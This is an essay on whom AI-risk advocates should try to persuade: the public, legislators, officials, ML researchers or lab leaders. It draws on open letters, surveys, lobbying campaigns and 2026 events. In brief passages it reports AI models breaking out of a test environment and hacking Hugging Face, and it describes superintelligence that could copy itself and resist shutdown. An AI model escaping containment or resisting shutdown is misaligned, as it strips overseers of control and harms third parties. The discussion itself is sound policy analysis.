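# Should AI risk advocacy target the public, policymakers, ML researchers or lab leaders?

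## Who AI risk advocates try to persuade, and how that changed

AI risk advocacy is the effort to convince people that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and to get someone to act on it. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future. Advocates argue that companies are working toward superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of thinking. They also argue that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably do what its makers intend, and that people might have no chance to correct the mistake afterwards.

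Anyone who accepts this still has to decide whom to persuade. Machine learning (ML) researchers build the systems. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable models, and their executives decide what to build and how fast. Legislators and officials can force those executives to act differently. Voters can put pressure on legislators, though most voters care more about other issues.

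Advocates distinguish the inside game, which relies on trusted access to labs and governments and usually happens out of public view, from the outside game, which applies public pressure through media, open letters, campaigns and protest. *The invisible side of AI governance*, by a co-founder of CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety) who has done both kinds of work, compares them. Outsiders can talk plainly about extinction and track press mentions, while insiders choose language that officials can safely repeat. About 70% of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker, and one of the co-founder's main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that briefs legislators on extinction risk, objects to that measure. He argues that officials cite ideas already inside the Overton window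 (the range of policies people can propose without being dismissed as extreme), so a high count may only mean that the insider has learned to ask for what was coming anyway.

### Chains of persuasion

Advocates often address one group in order to move another. A campaign may urge people to write to their legislators in support of a law that would change what a lab does. A paper on how AI systems deceive their overseers addresses researchers, who may change a lab's training practices without a law. Some advocates also use public opinion in private lobbying. CeSIA's staff cite a poll in which French respondents favored "red lines" for AI by nine to one to assure political advisers in private that they can back such limits at no political risk.

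Much of the disagreement about audiences is about which step between persuading people and getting action is failing. Wilson, an advocate of public outreach, thinks it is the labs' response. Market incentives and international competition mean that no company will slow down voluntarily, however well its staff understand the danger, so only a mass movement can force governments to step in. The CeSIA co-founder doubts that persuading legislators leads to government action, at least in France, where the European Union has already legislated and a handful of advisers in the executive handle most of what remains. The co-founder therefore prefers briefing the two or three advisers who matter to winning over parliament, but grants that legislators are more worth persuading in Britain, where backbenchers can force the government to act. The two camps' disagreement may therefore be more about how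 governments work than about persuasion.

Events in Washington in September 2026 suggest how far persuading one group can influence another. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a public warning about the rush to superintelligence (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). About a week later, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026). They cited the companies' incident disclosures, so it is hard to judge how much Coxon influenced them. Their effort stalled for the time being, with President Trump having just called fears about AI a "hoax" and the House leaving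 for a recess that would run through the midterm elections.

### Why early advocates stayed quiet

For years, most AI risk advocacy took place among researchers, executives and the policymakers they happened to know, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts. Much of the money and talent came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour, and people in EA trusted long technical posts and closed meetings more than newspapers.

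Early advocates were cautious about speaking publicly because they expected ridicule. The idea of machines ending humanity was associated with science fiction, and researchers or officials who raised it risked their reputations. Even in May 2023, the organizers of a statement on extinction felt they had to say in its preamble that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the worst risks, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted.

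They also feared that telling the world superintelligence might be possible, and might give its owner enormous power, would start a race to build it. This worry looks reasonable in hindsight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the warning to many readers and, according to Transformer, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. But the readers who responded by starting a lab were technologists and their backers, not members of the general public. So if the episode is evidence against spreading the idea, it is at least as much evidence against spreading it in Silicon Valley as among the public.

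Both reasons became much weaker within months of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Anyone with a browser could now talk to a system that answered in fluent prose, which made the warnings sound less like fiction. The big technology companies were soon competing openly, so staying quiet could no longer prevent a race.

The inside game continued and did well for a while. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, and testing and transparency requirements in the EU's 2024 AI Act. Trump later rescinded the order, and the EU moved to delay and weaken its act. The outside game grew during the same period, as protest groups such as PauseAI appeared and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, began appealing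 to the public.

### Open letters

Open letters were the first form of public pressure that AI risk advocates used on a large scale. They suit a movement with many eminent sympathizers and few ordinary supporters because they take few resources and turn private opinions into a public list of names.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Within days, FLI explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request did not cover other AI research or products already on the market. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the signers included business figures such as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the prominent AI researchers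 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and three researchers from DeepMind. None of the labs paused, and Musk announced a new lab of his own that July.

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy. The signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Because it proposed no policy, the statement could attract people who would not have supported a pause, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also listed Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia, and noted that nobody from Meta's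 leadership had signed. The organizers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window. The statement didn't commit anyone in particular to act, and it would be hard to name a law that followed from it, but it received a burst of news coverage and campaigners have quoted it ever since.

In October 2025 FLI again made a public demand, this time for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely. The signatories were deliberately varied. Fortune (2025) described a mix of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) listed the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser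 Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the pope, and Prince Harry. The lab chiefs of 2023 are not among these prominent names. More than 1,000 experts and public figures signed at first, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon put the total above 50,000.

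Only governments could enforce such a prohibition, and FLI published a poll with the statement to show them that voters would approve. The poll found that 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety, and 5% supported unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, overstated this result when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence," since only 64% had favored waiting. No government has enacted the prohibition, but the coalition continued after the news coverage faded. The organizations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, together with FLI, ControlAI and Pause AI.

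The major letter of 2026 came from inside the labs. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on July 28 with 1,134 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and had more than 1,200 a day later. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Two weeks earlier, over 200 economists, researchers and executives had issued a separate warning about AI's economic consequences (CMS, *‘We Must Act Now’*, 2026).

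Outsiders had asked the labs to stop in 2023, but now lab employees were asking a government to make slowing down possible. They wanted the option to slow down and were not yet asking to use it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same article describes two obstacles: roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on the AI story, and both labs and policymakers fear handing the lead to China.

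### Signatures as evidence

Campaigners have probably found the signatories' names more useful than the statements' requests. A legislator with half an hour cannot check a technical argument about why an AI system might pursue the wrong goals, but can see at once that the heads of three AI companies signed a statement containing the word "extinction." ControlAI asks British parliamentarians to support a statement that opens by recalling what AI scientists and company chiefs agreed to in 2023. Russell similarly defended the superintelligence statement as a modest safety requirement for a technology that could cause human extinction "according to its developers."

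The argument has reached at least one member of Congress. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked in November 2026 how many more of the labs' "engineers and scientists" would have to warn about the consequences of inaction before Congress regulated the industry. It is unclear whether the warnings changed her mind or were only useful rhetoric.

A signature is more persuasive when the signer has less to gain from it. A chief executive's admission that the product might kill everyone persuades people because it seems to go against the company's interest, but skeptics doubt that it does. Anthropic called for a global pause mechanism in June 2026, days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and Scientific American reported the suspicion that such announcements are a business strategy to draw regulators' attention to the frontier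 while the company keeps racing toward it. That suspicion is harder to sustain about a thousand employees of bitterly competing firms, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that agreement on this scale was striking. Still, neither the 2023 sentence nor the 2026 request interrupted training at any signer's employer for even a day, so the lists are decent evidence that people close to the technology take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of what they would give up to reduce it.

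Citing experts has not been shown to persuade ordinary readers better than explaining the risk. Wilson had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts on AI risk, one of which relied on expert opinion and mentioned the signers of the pause letter. The differences between the four were not statistically significant, but with about 25 readers per text, the study could only have detected a large difference.

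### Coverage without lasting interest

Wilson also argues that the attention the letters won didn't last. The 2023 statement was widely covered, but extinction risk mostly dropped out of the major media over the next couple of years. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, journalists covered it as a corporate drama. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that startled the industry in early 2025, few asked about safety. This is one close observer's impression rather than a count of articles, but polls are consistent with it. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 67% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried little or not at all about AI. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic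 group. The problem was less that people disbelieved the risk than that it had low salience, meaning they thought it less important than other issues.

None of this isolates the effect of the letters, which would require measuring the same people's views before and after. The subject's low salience in 2025 is consistent with the letters having achieved nothing or having kept it from falling further. Events seem to have had more effect. The CeSIA co-founder thinks that Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from general release, raised more concern than any open letter, though mostly about hacking and hardly at all about losing control of AI. *Pacing the Frontier* came out a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, so nobody can cleanly separate the attention it received from the alarm that already existed.

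The 2023 organizers, though, were trying to shift the Overton window, which is easier than creating mass concern, and they had more success with that. Three years after a preamble about how hard it was to raise the subject, the head of OpenAI was discussing a slowdown with reporters on Capitol Hill. Better models and a frightening summer explain much of that change. But one of the CeSIA co-founder's colleagues argues that outside pressure may have made it possible for insiders to push at all. The co-founder partly agrees, saying that many officials were easier to reach once the English-language press took AI risk seriously. If so, the letters helped the insiders even though most of the public forgot them.

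## The case for persuading researchers and lab leaders

Researchers are a small audience with several kinds of power. No lab can train a model without them, and the best are so scarce that employers compete hard to keep them. Governments rely on them for technical advice, and their reputations affect whether others take a warning seriously. Those inside labs can also refuse an assignment or tell the public what they have seen.

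Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the usual examples of what one convinced scientist can do. In May 2023 Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Bengio said that year that he saw a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic," a remark that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites in its case for halting the race. Bengio testified to the US Senate in July, and after Britain's AI safety summit in November he took charge of an international scientific report on AI risks. An ordinary campaigner could not have done all this in a few months. But campaigners should be careful about claiming credit, since both men traced their change of mind largely to how capable the new language models were.

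Eminent scientists can also make a warning less credible. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, put the chance of catastrophe below 1%. Legislators who don't want to act can cite his estimate as a reason.

Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, was far less famous. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote in a post that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all," and it drew 24 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Thompson's *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) reports that dozens of politicians called for new safety rules. Others then spoke up. A researcher still at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could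 kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Coxon is a slightly awkward example for anyone who wants sympathizers to join labs, because he had his largest known influence on the day he left.

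### What researchers believe

Advocates often cite an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

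Grace and colleagues reported that between 38% and 51% of the survey's respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. *An International Agreement* uses the 38% figure to support its claim of a "broad consensus" about the threat, which is a stretch, because the other 62% gave less than 10%. Still, people would find a median of 5% alarming in almost any other industry. Respondents broadly agreed that safety research deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

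O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a different question in *What are AI researchers worried about?* and got very different results. In mid-2024 they invited nearly 100,000 researchers who had published on AI to take part, and analyzed 4,260 responses. Asked for their single biggest worry about AI, only 3% of respondents named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

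O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the 2023 survey for treating researchers as having a special ability to forecast, and point out that an organization focused on existential risk ran it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods. Either way, the two results are compatible, because someone can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% is probably more sobering for advocates, because people tend to work on what worries them most.

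Convincing researchers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is coming does not seem to be enough either. In the 2024 survey, those who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%), but they were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Both surveys predate the events of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development. This may well reflect a real shift, but the surveys can't show a trend because they asked different people different questions. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 question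 that same month, but still used the researchers' answers from 2023 for comparison.

### Unfamiliar or unconvinced?

If the doubters just haven't heard the arguments, better explanations should help. Field tested this idea in a small survey that got 111 responses from about 1,090 invitations. He asked about "instrumental convergence," the idea that an AI with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, because they help it achieve that goal. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Those who knew the term better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks.

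But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Some of the correlation may come from safety researchers in the sample, who know the vocabulary because they already worry about AI risk. Vocabulary is also a poor test of whether someone has encountered an idea. About half of the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, so some of them accepted the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term. And 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning.

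Field also tried to persuade participants by having each read one of four passages: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that avoided AGI. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but the result is some evidence that one good essay would not convince most skeptics.

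Much of the doubt looks like considered disagreement about the technology. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey of 475 members of an AI scientific society, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone with that view can understand instrumental convergence and still think it irrelevant to today's systems.

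New evidence can change such a view. At Anthropic, the share of research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to a South Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*. Such figures will probably persuade more researchers than another introduction to the theory. Field also mentions Vael Gates's 2022 interviews with about 100 AI experts, which suggested that researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical argument.

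### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Lab leaders are an even smaller audience, and they can delay a release or spend more on safety without waiting for a law.

Open Philanthropy, a large EA-aligned funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, made the best-known attempt to gain this kind of influence. In 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, were already its technical advisers.

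For several years the strategy seemed to work. OpenAI hired people who cared about alignment, and in 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI's board could also fire the chief executive. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year.

In November 2023, Toner and three other directors used that authority to fire Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them also stood to gain from a share sale that the firing had put in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

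The directors had the formal power that comes with a board seat, but it was useless without the staff's support. The episode therefore supports persuading researchers, who showed that they could overturn a decision at a frontier lab in less than a week, although they used that power to keep their chief executive. It is weaker evidence of how a board would fare in an open dispute over safety, because the directors never said that such a dispute had caused the firing.

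### What the labs asked for in 2026

By autumn 2026 lab leaders were publicly saying what Open Philanthropy could only have hoped to hear in 2017. After Coxon resigned, several chief executives called for a slowdown (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that they wanted to give regulation time to catch up. Later that month tech chief executives urged the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

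In November OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft joined seven other companies and six countries in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate". But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the agreement has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

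A September paper by 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, was much more specific. The researchers want companies to report how far they have automated their own research, and regulators to station inspectors inside those companies, according to Olson's (2026) Axios article, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. They also want a way to cut back or pause development at companies that fail safety standards.

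Most of this calls for governments to act first. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. Anthropic held back its Mythos model by choice, but in 2026 it had to suspend two later models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026).

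### Did the warnings help build the labs?

Critics of persuading researchers and lab leaders argue that this approach helped create the problem. People who feared what AI labs might build played some part in the origins of three leading ones. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In 2023 he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI and one of the earliest people to warn about AI, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Amodei and other OpenAI staff with safety concerns left to found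 Anthropic in 2021.

Some safety researchers accept the criticism. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, reports that the mistakes they named most often included supporting the leading companies, which fed the AI race. Other interviewees thought the mistake had been advocating a pause.

Estimating how much the warnings sped up AI development is much harder. Google researchers did not need a fear of extinction to invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A stronger example of such an effect is the technique Christiano and colleagues developed, partly as a step toward alignment, to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

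Critics also accuse labs of safetywashing, which means using safety work or language to make continued AI development look more responsible than it is. A safety team can reassure recruits and regulators even if it can't stop a launch. OpenAI dissolved its superintelligence team in May 2024, less than a year after promising it a large amount of computing power. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products." Safety research can mislead people too. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks closely track a model's general ability, so a lab could report progress on safety simply by building a stronger model.

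The reply is that someone would have built these systems anyway, and that labs without safety-minded people would be worse. Some evidence supports this. When the Future of Life Institute graded companies' safety practices in summer 2025, it gave Anthropic a C+ and Meta and xAI a D. But leaders who already care about safety may both hire safety-minded staff and adopt better policies, so the grades do not show what the staff changed. Better evidence would be a record of launches that safety teams delayed at real cost to the company, or a comparison of one lab's conduct before and after its safety staff left. OpenAI since 2024 would be an obvious case, though the company holds most of the records.

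Even a lab that is better than its rivals can make them go faster. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement against Anthropic, the company it had graded highest the year before.

### Chinese scientists as a route to Beijing

American officials often answer calls for a slowdown by pointing to China, and Trump did so again in 2026. Some advocates therefore try to reach the Chinese government through Chinese scientists, whom it is more likely to trust than foreign campaigners. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Bengio, Russell and other Western researchers together with Chinese colleagues such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines," including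 that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization, continues the work between meetings, which includes publishing reports in English on Chinese safety research and policy.

This route may well reach officials. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who has taken part in the dialogues, has also chaired a government expert committee on AI governance.

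Governments have since begun talking too. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue*. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails," and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control," according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Two months earlier, TechRadar had reported that China was calling the American labs' talk of a slowdown a "Cold War tactic."

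The scientists showed that eminent Chinese researchers share these worries, and they put specific limits in writing before the two governments did. Nobody has shown that they brought about the 2026 talks. Both governments had their own reasons to talk, including a summer of AI incidents, and Xi had already agreed with Biden in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The phrase "human control" is too common to trace to anyone. A joint ban on AI systems improving themselves without human approval would be much better evidence of the scientists' influence, because they asked for exactly that in Beijing in 2024. The two governments have not announced one.

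## The case for persuading officials and legislators

A government can make every company in its territory slow down, including those whose staff and leaders remain unconvinced. Some advocates therefore try to persuade the officials who write policy, while others approach legislators, who can pass laws or press ministers to act.

### Private advice to ministers

When Charbel, the CeSIA co-founder, started working on policy, he used what he calls the "bazooka": he arrived with prepared talking points and went through them regardless of what the other person needed that day. He thinks this is acceptable with legislators, because there are hundreds of them and some bad meetings are tolerable, but in a ministry only three or four people may matter, and they all know each other.

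Charbel now prefers to begin as a "useful assistant." He finds out what an adviser is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if the subject isn't his main concern. In a typical note, he tells the adviser that a measure is politically safe because another official document already uses the same wording. Weeks or months later, the adviser may call with a question closer to catastrophic risk. By then Charbel is a trusted advisor and can say what he really believes. He warns that an insider who never says what he believes risks becoming a sycophant.

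CeSIA has made small but real gains by helping to add questions on whistleblower protection and thresholds for unacceptable risk to the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 reporting framework in which companies publish answers to a standard list of questions. The questions don't restrict what companies do, but critics can hold a company to a threshold it has published.

Charbel favors persuading the executive partly because the EU's AI Act doesn't cover military AI or models that a company uses only internally, and he expects only executive decisions to deal with them. But outsiders can't check this kind of advocacy to officials. A commenter from the same French policy circles pointed out that it attracts no criticism and has no visible failures, so nothing corrects it when it is bad. One clumsy memo could turn an adviser against everyone who raises AI risk, and the other advocates would never learn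 why the adviser didn't answer their emails.

Access also depends on who holds office. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the work of many well-placed people, required companies to tell the government when they trained the most powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. Because the order hadn't needed a vote in Congress, President Trump could cancel it on his own, and he did so on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

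Other insider gains have lasted longer. A Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has survived a change of governing party and a second change of prime minister. In November 2026 it briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on AI systems that might soon improve themselves without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute may have lasted because it offers each new government expertise it wants, while Biden's order mostly placed duties on companies that the next president wanted to free from regulation.

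### Fellowships in Washington

Fellowships funded by outside organizations place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks, usually for a year or two. The host directs the fellow's daily work and gets expertise it could not otherwise afford. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy, runs the best-known program in AI safety. Its supporters hope that when a senator asks what to do about AI, somebody in the office will already understand it. Charbel credits Horizon and two other programs, Talos and ML4Good, with "a few placements in very relevant institutions."

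The backlash started in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Critics, many of them on the left, said the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and steer them toward licensing rules that suited OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Politico then reported that RAND, a research organization that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft Biden's order. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions and doesn't direct its fellows' work. Effective altruists weren't the only outside funders, since Politico found that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies supporting another group of AI fellows in Congress.

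After Trump returned to office, the loudest attacks came from the right. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He and the earlier critics wanted very different policies, but they similarly complained that people had used money and connections to get a hearing for ideas that voters had not asked for. Funders can answer part of this complaint by publishing who pays each fellow. Showing what the fellows changed is much harder, because a staffer's work goes out under a senator's name.

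### Superintelligence as a security threat

Both insiders and campaigners have presented superintelligence as a matter of national security, which officials already take seriously and fund generously. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, does this in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published in 2026 by RUSI, a London defense think tank. He argues that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down, so governments should treat it as a hostile actor in its own right. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists calculated that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Browne says that AI scientists today offer no such reassurance, and that no state gains from a technology nobody can control. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence domestically and then build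 a coalition for a global ban.

His claim about shared interests holds only if governments believe that nobody could control superintelligence, because a government that thought it could control it would want to build it first.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, take that rivalry for granted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with cyberattacks at first and by bombing data centers if necessary, and that fear of this should deter every state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and combine it with keeping chips and models away from terrorists and building more chips at home. They oppose a secret American "Manhattan Project"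 for superintelligence because China would notice and respond. But deterrence requires a line that both sides can see being crossed. That may be harder to see with AI than with a missile launch, because a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one answering customers' questions.

In March 2025, Leicht warned in his policy newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that AI's move into national security was not inevitable, and that treating it as inevitable could be a "self-fulfilling prophecy." An advocate might tell a defense ministry that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in history, hoping the ministry will prevent it, but the ministry might try to acquire it instead, since buying weapons is part of its job. Some of Bostrom's readers in Silicon Valley had already responded to his warning by starting a lab.

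Even within the British campaign for a ban, people draw different conclusions from the security argument. Browne says that real "AI sovereignty" means keeping humans in control. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would include official recognition of the threat and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities" (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026).

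### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is to brief every relevant lawmaker and official on extinction risk and ask each to take a public position. Andrea (2026), of ControlAI, says that most decision-makers have never heard of the risk, and that governments will not take on the burden of preventing it until they are convinced of the risk. ControlAI mostly addresses legislators. It wants them to persuade their governments to form a coalition that can stop the labs with inspections and sanctions, much as states have tried to limit nuclear weapons.

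lgonza and a co-author assessed the British campaign up to May 5, 2026. In December 2024 ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament. Over the next 16 months about three advisers held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians signed the campaign's statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, in roughly equal numbers in the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Both assessors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI supplied some of the data and had the chance to comment on the draft. The assessors disclose these ties, and they conclude that ControlAI should get more money.

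The assessors put the campaign's conversion rate at about 48.5%, counting only politicians who did not support it before the meeting. Applied to 160 meetings, that rate yields about 78 supporters, which leaves about 47 who must have signed by other routes. The rate excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting, and the assessors attribute only five to ten signatures to constituents' emails. The figure of 78 is probably a little high, because some meetings were with people who already agreed or who, like the prime minister's staff, could not sign. So the briefings seem to work on many of the people who accept one, but they don't account for all the signatures.

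ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which the politicians signed, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security." It asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI but doesn't mention a ban. The government had already promised such regulation, so a Labour MP could sign the statement without opposing party policy.

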